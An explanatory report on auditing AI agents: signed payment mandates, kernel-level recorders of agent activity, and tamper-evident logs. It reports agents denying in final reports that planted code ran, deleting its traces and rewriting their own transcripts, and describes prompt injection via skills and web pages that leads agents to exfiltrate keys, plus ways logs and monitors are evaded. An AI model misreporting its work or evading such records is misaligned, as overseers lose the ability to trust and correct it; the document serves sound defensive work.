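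A valid chain is evidence that the agent stayed within the user's limits, but not that it chose well or that nobody manipulated it. Mastercard also separates fields that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand, colour and size, which only provide context. Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, writes that section 9.2 of the specification reserves a place for attestations about the agent, and that a companion document lists trust in the agent's behaviour as a gap the specification leaves open. Pico is promoting a product meant to fill this gap, but the limitation also follows from the design, since none of the three layers contains evidence of how the agent made its choice.

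### The move to the FIDO Alliance

In April 2026 Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, describes AP2 as the way the parties define and communicate what the user has authorised, and Verifiable Intent as the way they prove it. Either can work without the other. He argues that without a common standard, separate protocols would come to express consent and limits in incompatible ways, so a bank might not be able to interpret a mandate from an unfamiliar agent.

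Two of the alliance's working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, are continuing work on AP2. The published specifications are early versions, 0.2 for AP2 and a 0.1 draft for Verifiable Intent. AP2 builds on IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a credential format that was also still a draft in February.

There is little sign so far that signed user instructions are being used in agent payments. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. In March, Fourez (2026) announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service in the coming months. The announcement quoted supportive statements from payment companies such as Adyen and Worldpay, but these show only interest. Pico describes the system as live in production, which is hard to reconcile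 with a specification marked as a draft.

Shopping agents are already on sale, and some use the merchant's ordinary website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready merchants are for agents, reports that one large AI assistant scaled back checkout inside its chat in March 2026 and sent buyers to the merchant's own checkout. Existing systems expect a human click, which the merchant gets if the user completes the purchase there. If an agent fills in the page instead, the merchant may have neither that click nor a mandate from the user.

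### Close to the main stage

The concert-goer set three conditions. Software can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but none of the constraints that AP2 defines covers the position of a seat. The agent has several ways to handle this:

- **List acceptable tickets.** AP2 lets a mandate name the products that the agent may buy. If the seller has published its ticket categories, the agent can list "floor, front" and "floor, middle", and the user can correct the list before approving it. This doesn't work if the seller publishes the categories only when sales open.
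- **Use a new kind of constraint.** Anyone can define one by giving it a name, a format and a method of evaluation, for example a maximum distance from the stage in metres. The seller has to support it, because AP2 requires a check to fail if it involves an unknown constraint.
- **Ask the user again.** A seller that can't evaluate a condition can return an error that brings the user back to approve the actual seats. This is the most reliable option, but a popular concert may sell out before the user responds.
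- **Leave the condition out.** The mandate then covers any two tickets under 1,000 dollars, including seats in the back row.

The last option is the easiest for the agent and causes no errors. A seller may also ask for confirmation when a request isn't for a specific product, but a seller with back-row tickets left has little reason to interrupt a sale that passes every check. AP2 lost some of the evidence of what the user wanted when it moved from free text to conditions that software can check, because free text would at least have preserved the user's words for a later dispute.

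In AP2's sample mandate, the product identifier specifies a women's size 9 shoe, so the seller's software can reject a size 8. Verifiable Intent's description instead lists size among the fields that only provide context. Two mandates can therefore show the user the same request but give different protection, depending on which field holds the detail.

### When the agent drafts the request

A condition that software can check may still be wrong, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent interprets the user's request. If the agent writes a maximum of 2,000 dollars because it took the 1,000 as a price per ticket, the trusted surface will display 2,000 and, once the user approves, sign it as the user's instruction.

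The trusted surface gives users a chance to notice problems, but how often they would is unknown. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve nearly all permission prompts, which suggests they may often miss problems here too. People may read more carefully when their own money is at stake.

Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2 purchases, ten of which involve mandates whose content differs from what the user intended. They rated eight of the 48 as high risk in at least one type of deployment. The ratings assume that the companies involved have added no safeguards, so they describe the worst case. Overall, they found that valid signatures don't ensure a purchase reflects the user's wishes if somebody has manipulated the information the agent worked from. Earlier studies of AP2 version 0.1 had found similar manipulation, as well as ways to reuse mandates, and version 0.2 fixes some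 of these problems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2 and three other protocols, notes that the failure patterns are not unique to agent payments.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, point out when the mandate doesn't restrict who can receive the money, and sign only what it has displayed. They also recommend that it reject a maximum above the user's own limit. To do that, the screen has to get the limit from the user, not the agent, for instance by having the user type "1000" into a box. Zhu and Wang's intent certificates follow the same principle, since the server derives them only from the user's authenticated message.

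The shop could use this for the refund on order 4417 by having its website show the customer two buttons, "Refund 80 dollars" and "Send a replacement", and pass the choice directly to the gate in place of the agent's paraphrase of the complaint. The website's record of the choice would probably be enough without a signature, because the shop runs both the website and the gate. The signatures in AP2 are worth the extra work because the wallet, the merchant and the agent's maker are separate companies, and each may later have a reason to deny its part.

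### Valid orders that are still poor purchases

*RAILS* describes how a purchase can satisfy a Verifiable Intent credential even if the user gets the wrong product. The user wants a 100-watt charger of a particular model. The credential permits certain merchants and a price of up to $60, but doesn't specify the wattage. The agent finds a charger for $45 at an approved merchant, and every signature and limit checks out. If the merchant delivers a 60-watt version, the credential is still valid. *RAILS* therefore adds a separate requirement that the delivered charger's wattage match what the user wanted.

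AP2's documentation acknowledges that an agent may choose badly, and the protocol relies on the constraints to cap the damage. For the concert, the user can lose at most 1,000 dollars, provided that the wallet prevents a second purchase. That guarantee is useful to someone who lets an agent shop unsupervised, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But the agent could still pay 990 dollars for tickets that another approved seller offers for 600.

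Whether such a purchase was careless depends on what the agent saw when it made its choice. Perhaps the cheaper tickets had already sold out, or the seller's page didn't mention that a pillar blocks the view. The seller's signed order can include some of the terms, such as the 30-day return policy in AP2's sample order, but it doesn't include terms that appeared only on the web page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that the only record of the terms displayed when the agent decided is the agent's own. A mandate can prove what the user authorised, but to find out what the agent did with that authority, an investigator needs a record that the agent didn't write.

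## Recording agent activity from the operating system

An agent's program usually keeps its own log, with a line for each tool call and its result. But a single call can start work that the log doesn't record. Suppose the shop's coding agent runs a script called check.sh while fixing the rounding error in the refund program. The log shows the command and whether it finished without an error. If the script read a hundred files, started other programs and contacted a server, the log won't show any of that unless the script printed it.

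*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack that uses a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attacker adds a line to the skill telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private keys, then runs the check that the task needs.

| Agent's own log | Operating system's record |
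|---|---|
| Ran sync_cache.sh, which finished without an error | sync_cache.sh started |
| | curl, a program for transferring data, opened a private key |
| | curl connected to drop.example.net |

An agent may also be able to change its log. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested three coding tools with their permission checks switched off. In Claude Code and Codex CLI, the agent could rewrite its own transcript. In Gemini CLI, the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs. A monitor that covered only the file tool would have missed those writes.

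Records from outside the agent have already exposed false reports. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave agents a data task in a folder with a planted Python file. The file had the same name as a standard library module, so code that loaded that module could run the planted file instead. A file monitor outside the agent's environment helped to establish that the planted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. The agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports on those trials. In three of the 13, they denied that the code had run, although in one of those three trials it had run 19 times. In ten trials, agents also deleted or overwrote the file that the planted code left behind, so inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been enough.

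### The kernel, system calls and eBPF

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Other programs can't normally use the disk or the network directly, so they go through the kernel by making system calls. On Linux, execve starts a program, openat opens a file and connect opens a network connection. A script missing from the agent's log still has to make such calls, so a recorder in the kernel can observe it without the agent's cooperation.

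eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel, such as the start of a system call. Each time a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the attached program, which can note which process made the call and which file it named. Faulty code inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier checks each eBPF program before it loads. The verifier rejects programs that might never finish or that might access memory unsafely. According to *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026), eBPF programs store data in shared tables called maps, which ordinary programs can also read.

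### AgentSight

A list of system calls doesn't show what the model was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an early design that combines the kernel's record with the model's messages. Its method, boundary tracing, records activity at two boundaries that the agent has to cross, the kernel and the network connection to the model.

TLS encrypts messages between the agent's program and the model provider. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to the functions that encrypt and decrypt these messages on the agent's machine, and copies the text before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. A second eBPF program records new processes, opened files and network connections. It follows the agent's process and all its descendants, and filters out the rest of the machine's activity.

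AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model's response to later system calls:

- **Process ancestry:** the agent's process, or one of its descendants, made the call.
- **Timing:** the call came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the call.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

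| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The mean is 2.9%, so the paper's figure of "less than 3%" holds only on average. Three runs are also too few to measure such small differences reliably. When Bühler and colleagues timed their own monitoring tools over ten runs per condition, the standard deviation was between 7% and 85% of the median. They found no significant slowdown, but their test could have detected only a large one.

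In a security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt that made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged record and rated it as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the task. The test shows that the method can condense an attack into a record a reviewer could read, but one case doesn't show how often the second model would miss an attack or flag harmless work.

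### Following an agent's work through files

All three of AgentSight's clues can fail if the agent leaves something for another program to run. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cron, the Linux service that runs scheduled jobs. An agent writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. When cron starts the script, the agent may have exited long ago. The script's process doesn't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second.

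Two newer systems solve this by attaching marks to files. Agent-Warden, which Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, published in September, begins by marking the agent's process and then applies four rules:

1. When a marked process starts another process, the new one gets the mark.
2. When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark and keeps it if somebody renames the file.
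3. When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent gets the mark.

Agent-Warden waits for the kernel to report that an operation succeeded, so a failed file write doesn't create a false link. In the main test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program later read. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent's software reports, recorded no link between the script and the program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two machines. Cui and colleagues had designed the chain in advance, so the result confirms that the rules work as intended but doesn't show that they would be accurate on a busy server.

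The rules could easily link too much. If a backup program reads one marked file, the program becomes marked, and so does everything it writes afterwards. The fourth rule can also mark a parent that never used its child's output.

AgentLoupe, published in October, makes the marks more specific. It numbers each exchange with the model and attaches that number to the processes, files and network connections that follow from the exchange. An investigator can then trace an action to a particular exchange, not just to the agent. A new prompt gets a new number with a reference to any earlier one, so separate requests don't merge into a single chain.

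In the cron test, AgentLoupe traced the later network connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In another test, one session added a harmful command to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session ran it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the number attached to the file. Bao and colleagues report only these two cases and have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones.

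| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes and files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network connections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model's messages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can link a delayed job to the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measured overhead | 0.4 to 4.9% | 0.2 to 3.5% | 4.5 to 8.0% |

The overhead figures come from different tests. Agent-Warden's come from 90 rounds of an artificial workload that repeated process and file operations. Bao and colleagues made a fairer comparison of AgentSight and AgentLoupe by running both on the same machine, five times per task. Both added 4.5% overhead when the agent studied a repository. When it wrote code, AgentSight added 2.5% and AgentLoupe added 8.0%. When it compiled code, AgentSight added 1.7% and AgentLoupe added 7.7%.

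### A changed file missing from the trace

Suppose the shop lets its coding agent merge changes to test files without review. The agent asks to merge one, and its trace reads: "Changed only tests/test_rounding.py. All 14 tests pass." The gate gets the kernel's record directly from the recorder. Simplified, and with the number that the kernel gives each process, it looks like this:

```
14:02:07  agent (310)         writes  tests/test_rounding.py
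14:02:09  agent (310)         starts  run_tests.sh (342)
14:02:09  run_tests.sh (342)  starts  python (343)
14:02:10  python (343)        writes  /srv/shop/refund_limits.json
```

The last file sets the largest refund that the shop pays automatically. It is outside the project folder, so comparing the project's code before and after would not reveal the change. The gate can proceed as follows:

1. Trace process 343 back through 342 to 310. The agent's work caused the write, not a colleague who happened to be using the same machine.
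2. List every file that these processes wrote and compare the list with the trace. The limits file is missing from the trace.
3. Compare the file's digest with one from before the session, because a program can write to a file without changing its contents.
4. If the digests differ, send the request to review with both versions of the file.

The mismatch proves that the trace is wrong, but not that the agent lied. The test script may have changed the limit temporarily and failed to restore it. The only output the model received may have been "14 passed", which doesn't mention the second file. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar comparison using a file monitor, and notes that the comparison doesn't make the agent's stated reasons more faithful.

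The same method can expose claims about work that never happened. In one of Bühler and colleagues' runs, an agent started a script meant to search Google Scholar. The system record showed that the script had contacted no server, so any claim that it had searched Google Scholar would have been false. As with chat logs, an event's absence from the record is evidence that it didn't happen only if the recorder ran throughout and covers that kind of event.

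### What the kernel's record can miss

A system call doesn't reveal its purpose. If an agent uses the command grep to search a whole disk for a word, the kernel records that it opened every file, including secret ones. An innocent search therefore looks much like an attempt to find passwords. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (AARM) bars vendors from claiming, on the basis of kernel monitoring alone, that a product meets its specification, because the kernel has no information about what the user asked for.

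Harmful changes can also look ordinary. Bühler and colleagues applied fixed rules to system calls in 50 runs. Agents carried out a planted attack in 18 of the runs, and the rules caught 14 of these attacks and raised no false alarms. In all four missed attacks, a script added an attacker's server to the list of places where a project uploads its code. The change was inside the agent's permitted folder, and nothing had been uploaded yet.

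Operating system records don't show what happens inside remote services. When the support agent requests the 80-dollar refund, the kernel can show a connection to the payment provider, and AgentSight may capture the request and the reply. The gate still needs a signed receipt from the provider to show what happened on the provider's servers.

Links based on timing can be wrong even when every recorded event happened. If the model sends two responses within half a second, a file opened just afterwards could belong to either. A slow program may also open the file after the time window has closed. Matching file names helps, but two commands can easily use the same file.

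Agent-Warden also misses some activity on the same machine. It doesn't cover memory-mapped files, which a program can change without making a write call each time. Its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts, so a job that runs at the next start-up would lose its link to the agent.

All these systems also depend on an uncompromised kernel, because an attacker who controls the kernel can hide or invent events. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that no attacker has taken control of it. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch off the recorder, so the shop should run the agent under an ordinary account.

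Capturing messages is less reliable than recording system calls, because encryption happens inside the agent's own program. Some agents have an encryption library built in, which the recorder has to find before it can capture the messages. A compromised program could also use a library that the recorder isn't set up to recognize. The kernel would still record the connection, but not the text of the messages.

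Without eBPF, some AgentSight features fall back on session files that the agent's own program writes, according to the project's software page (eunomia-bpf, *AgentSight*). These files are useful for finding bugs, but using them to verify the agent's work means trusting its own account again. A gate should accept a report from AgentSight only if the gate can confirm that the data came from the kernel.

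### Recording and blocking

AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe record what an agent does, but they don't stop it. In the limits file example, the record arrives in time to stop the merge, but the file has already changed. If the script had uploaded a private key instead, refusing the merge would not undo the upload.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to block actions inside the kernel. A rule can stop an agent from committing a change unless the tests have passed, even if the commit command is inside a script. ActPlane slowed agents by 1.9% and a more demanding compilation task by up to 8.4%. But a rule written for git may not cover another program that does the same job.

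*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holding its network requests at a proxy. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the recorded system calls comply with the policy. In the test script's case, Tether would discard the new limits file before it replaced the real one.

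Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its main test and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. It blocked 17 of those 74 because a command such as grep opened secret files. The test left out runs that Tether couldn't fully trace, such as those with background processes or database queries, so these results don't cover them. Sistla and colleagues suggest blocking such operations or asking the user, but a support agent that looks up orders in a database would then need constant approval.

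### The privacy cost of decrypted messages

A recorder that captures the support agent's messages also collects customers' names, addresses and complaints. For a coding agent, it may collect unpublished code. eunomia-bpf warns that recordings can include prompts, responses, file paths and message headers, and should be treated as sensitive. Headers often contain the access key for the model provider, so anyone who steals a recording might be able to use the shop's account.

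Even then, the shop can't read the full reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the capture removes only the TLS encryption, and the providers also encrypt the reasoning themselves.

Many checks don't need the messages. The gate found the missing file using only processes, file names and digests, and Agent-Warden's approach can supply these without reading prompts. A shop could record them by default and capture messages only for agents whose actions it must trace to a particular prompt. File names can be private too, but they usually reveal much less than a customer's conversation.

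Recordings also need protection from the agent. By default, AgentSight saves its recordings in the folder where it was started, which is often the agent's working folder. The agent can delete files there, including the recordings.

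## Tamper-evident records of what agents did

A gate often has to judge a request by what the agent has done before. Suppose the shop lets support-agent-02 refund up to 300 dollars a day without review. The agent has already refunded 60, 150 and 40 dollars today, so an 80 dollar refund for order 4417 would bring the total to 330, and the request should go to review. If somebody changes the 150 in the log to 15, the total comes to 195 and the gate allows the refund without review, even though everything in the new package is true.

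A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect changes to its entries, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual starting point is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one.

### A hash chain worked by hand

SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate on paper, so this example uses a toy digest:

digest = (31 × previous digest + amount) mod 97

"Mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 1 as the previous digest.

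| Entry | Refund | Previous digest | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 31 × 1 + 60 = 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 150 | 91 | 31 × 91 + 150 = 2,971 | 61 |
| 3 | 40 | 61 | 31 × 61 + 40 = 1,931 | 88 |

Now somebody changes the second refund to 15. When the gate recalculates that entry's digest, 31 × 91 + 15 is 2,836, which leaves a remainder of 23. The stored digest is 61, so the check fails at entry 2.

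A more careful attacker also replaces the stored 61 with 23. Entry 2 now passes, but entry 3 still gives 61 as the previous digest, so the check fails there. The attacker can then write 23 into entry 3 and recalculate its digest, which becomes 74. Every check now passes. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the chain ends in 74 instead of 88, which only someone who noted the 88 earlier can detect.

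Someone could also easily alter an entry without changing its toy digest. A refund of 53 dollars would give entry 2 the same digest as one of 150 dollars, because the amounts differ by 97. Nobody has published two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

### What the chain misses

As with ContextNest's document histories, anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the attacker deletes entry 3, the first two entries still pass every check, and the day's total falls to 210. The 80-dollar refund then brings it to 290 and gets through. Farley (2026) points out in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that the most recent record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

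The chain also can't correct an entry that was false from the start. If the agent's program records the 150-dollar refund as 15 dollars, the chain preserves the wrong amount. If the agent issues a refund from the shell and nothing records it, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry links to the last recorded one.

Finally, whoever keeps the log can fork it, which means maintaining two versions and showing each to a different reader. Both versions pass verification, and the readers discover the difference only if they compare what they received.

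### Signatures, anchors and Merkle trees

If the recorder signs every entry, an attacker without the signing key can't rebuild the chain. But the recorder's owner still can, and deleting the last entry leaves all the other signatures valid.

Anchoring deals with both problems. The shop regularly stores the latest digest and the number of entries where it can't later change them, such as with an outside auditor. If the auditor received "3 entries, ending in 88" at noon, the shop can no longer pass off a chain that ends in 74 or has only two entries. Anything the shop records after noon is unprotected until the next anchor. Farley warns that an anchor stored next to the log is worthless, because whoever deletes the records can delete the anchor too.

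An auditor may need to check one refund without seeing every other customer's. A Merkle tree makes this possible by combining digests in pairs until only one is left, called the root:

```
          root
         /    \
       AB      CD
      /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D
```

A to D are the digests of four entries, AB is the digest of A and B joined, and so on. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the shop gives the auditor that entry along with D and AB. The auditor computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, then compares the result with the anchored root. The other entries stay private. In a log of a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

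To check the shop's daily limit, though, the gate needs all the entries so it can add up the day's refunds. Proof that the 60-dollar refund is in the log doesn't show that there was no 150-dollar one.

When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, some software repeats the last one to fill the gap, so a log of A, B and C has the same root as a log of A, B, C and C. An attacker could use this to make one refund count twice. Sato (2026) corrected this flaw in the fifth version of the record format proposed in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*. That version also puts one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of joined digests before hashing them, so that one can't be mistaken for the other.

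### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and logs the decisions using both a hash chain and a Merkle tree. Its main weakness as evidence is that the logger runs "in the same process" as the agent (Microsoft, 2026).

In Microsoft's tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance*, the developer's own Python program creates the log and supplies the secret key that protects the log file. As with ZeroClaw's receipts, an attacker who takes over that program also gets the key and could use it to rebuild the log file so that every check passes. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit is application-layer software and doesn't isolate the agent at the operating-system level. It recommends adding containers and network rules to provide that isolation.

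The model can't reach the log just by producing text, so the toolkit still protects against a model that misreports its work. It protects much less against a compromised program or an agent that can run arbitrary code in the same process.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft of version 1.0, reveals three further gaps:

- The entry's digest leaves out some fields, including who approved the action, which policy version applied and the digest of the action's arguments. Somebody could change the approver's name without breaking the chain. Microsoft warns against relying on these fields to detect tampering and plans to cover them in version 1.1.
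- The queue that exports events to other systems holds 1,024 by default. When it is full, the toolkit discards the oldest event so as not to delay the agent. It counts the discarded events, but an attacker could flood the queue to push out an incriminating one.
- The preview version doesn't anchor anything outside the company. A shop can do this itself by regularly sending the Merkle root to an auditor.

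The log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action worked. For example, an "allow" entry for order 4417 doesn't show that the customer received 80 dollars.

### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) assume that an attacker will eventually take over the agent's machine. They aim to protect the entries made before the takeover and accept that nobody can trust what the machine records afterwards.

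The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, the policy's verdict, any human approval, the command that ran and its result. It also notes which documents and software versions were involved and which other agent, if any, requested the work. It leaves out the model's reasoning. It groups the entries into batches, called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree for each. With Mₜ as the root of batch t, it then computes:

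Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Each batch is linked to the one before, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte Rₜ on a public blockchain.

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions and tested which layers detected the change:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
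| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its digest. The Merkle tree detected them because the finished batch already included that digest. This works only if a copy of the root is kept where the attacker cannot alter it. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the machine could rebuild the tree as easily as the chain.

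Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, based on measured computing work and assumed prices. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity would be waiting to be anchored.

Few companies need a blockchain to make their records tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one in advance. A blockchain is most useful when two companies are already in dispute and have no third party they both trust. The anchor doesn't preserve the records, so somebody still has to keep a copy.

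The system also encrypts each event with a separate key, so the shop can decrypt three events for an auditor without revealing the rest. But all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, so anyone who obtained that key through a court order could decrypt every event in the batch.

Completeness is explicitly not a goal, and anchoring can't reveal a refund that bypassed the recorder.

### Proof of Execution

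Completeness is what Rhodes and Kang try to guarantee, by combining their rule that only one component holds the credentials with a strict order of events. For a refund, it goes like this:

1. The gate approves the refund.
2. The component with the payment key sends a record of the refund to a separate recorder.
3. The recorder adds the record to its log, signs it and confirms.
4. Only then does the component issue the refund.

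If only the recorder can make payments, every refund must have an earlier entry in the log. The guarantee fails if the payment key leaks, because somebody could then pay without making a record. It also depends on the recorder's signing key staying safe.

Recording first can create the opposite error. If the component crashes after step 3, the log contains a refund that never happened. For a daily limit, this is the safer mistake, because the gate would overcount the day's refunds and send a request to review unnecessarily.

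Rhodes and Kang also calculate a limit on how often a record could pass every check and still misrepresent what happened. In simplified form:

risk ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The three ε terms are the chances that an action escapes the record, that an undeclared input influences a step, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. With good cryptography the first term is tiny, so nearly all the risk comes from how the company runs the system. For example, a payment key might be left in a settings file, which a stronger signature would not fix.

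The prototype's checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. They rejected every altered record and every recorded action without a valid approval, in 10,000 trials of each kind. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms the mechanism but doesn't prove it secure. The trials also couldn't cover actions missing from the record, because the software checks only the record.

| | Agent Governance Toolkit | Agent Flight Recorder | Proof of Execution |
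|---|---|---|---|
| Where the recorder runs | In the agent's process | On the agent's machine, intercepting tool calls | In a component separate from the agent |
| Outside anchor | None in the preview | Public blockchain | Not part of the design |
| If recording or anchoring fails | The agent carries on, and exported events may be lost | The agent carries on without a new anchor | The action doesn't run |
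| Actions that bypass the recorder | Possible | Possible | Blocked if no other component has credentials |

The shop could combine the last two designs by recording each refund before payment and sending the log's latest digest to its auditor every few minutes. But a recorder failure would then stop all refunds.

### When integrity protection is missing

A company might not notice that its log has lost this protection. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* describes a test in which the developers removed parts of their approval system one at a time. They ran 24 scenarios on four types of agent software, giving 96 traces.

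| Version | Correct decisions | Sent to human review | Stable digest of the proof | Complete proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 29.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Without information about where data was going | 87.5% | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Without integrity protection | 100% | 29.2% | 0% | 70.8% |

Without integrity protection, the system made exactly the same decisions as before, but none of its proofs had a stable digest that an auditor could check later. That loss was probably almost automatic, because the developers removed the part that keeps the digest stable. The unchanged decisions are more instructive, because a company that tests only whether its gate allows and denies the right requests would not notice that the protection was missing. It needs a separate test, such as deliberately changing a stored record and confirming that verification fails.

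Integrity can still affect decisions despite this result. The test removed the protection without tampering with the records, so the gate's inputs stayed accurate and its decisions didn't change. When someone changes 150 to 15 in the refund log, the gate's decision changes too. The paper comes from a company, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the scenarios are not public.

### Two drafts at the IETF

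Farley and Sato both published their formats as individual drafts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Neither draft is a standard, although Sato's is marked "Standards Track", the status its author hopes for.

Farley's draft defines a signed receipt for each decision a gate makes. An "allow" receipt shows that the gate gave permission, but the draft forbids treating it as evidence that the action ran. The draft also forbids using a public key that arrives inside the receipt unless the reader can confirm the key independently. Otherwise, a forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the problem.

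Sato's draft requires the gate to sign a Merkle root of all of a session's events before the session can close. If signing fails, the session stays open and the system raises an alert. This is much stricter than Microsoft's approach of dropping old events.

Sato adds a hash chain inside each session and argues that an attacker who forged the signature couldn't also repair the chain. But the published formula applies SHA-256 to six ordinary fields with no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the records can recalculate the chain. Sato acknowledges a larger problem, that an attacker who controls the gate can sign false records without stealing the key. The draft proposes running the gate on attested hardware to address this.

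### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months in most cases.

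The Act classes uses such as screening job applicants as high-risk. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside this category.

Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other form of tamper evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues also read it as not requiring them. An ordinary log could therefore meet its wording, but a company would find it harder to defend such a log if accused of editing the records. Sato's draft states that its format satisfies the third paragraph of Article 12, but that paragraph contains the list of requirements for biometric systems, and a statement in a draft can't settle whether the format complies with the law.

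Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act, because the postponement changes it by more than a year.

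### Records that outlive their signatures

A gate usually relies on a signature for a few minutes, but an auditor may need to check the same record years later. By then, the signature method may no longer be secure.

Farley's receipts and Sato's session records can both use Ed25519 signatures, as Epistemic Guard's receipts do. A large enough quantum computer could break these signatures. Someone who could forge them in 2030 could write a false refund record, date it December 2026 and sign it so that it verifies with the shop's old public key. The signatures on the shop's genuine records would then no longer distinguish them from forgeries.

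An anchor from 2026 would still distinguish them, because the forged record wouldn't match the root the auditor received at the time. This check relies on the hash function and the auditor's copy, not the shop's signature. Farley expects SHA-256 to remain secure against the quantum attacks known today.

For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures take up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so signing every entry would make the shop's log much larger. Signing one Merkle root per batch avoids most of that extra storage. Farley's format also allows a chain to switch signature methods partway through, so the shop wouldn't have to start a new log.

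Sato also requires companies to keep retired public keys available for at least as long as the records they verify. If somebody steals a signing key, the company should publish the period when it was exposed and treat records from that period as suspect. It should not re-sign those records, because replacing old signatures would itself be a form of tampering.

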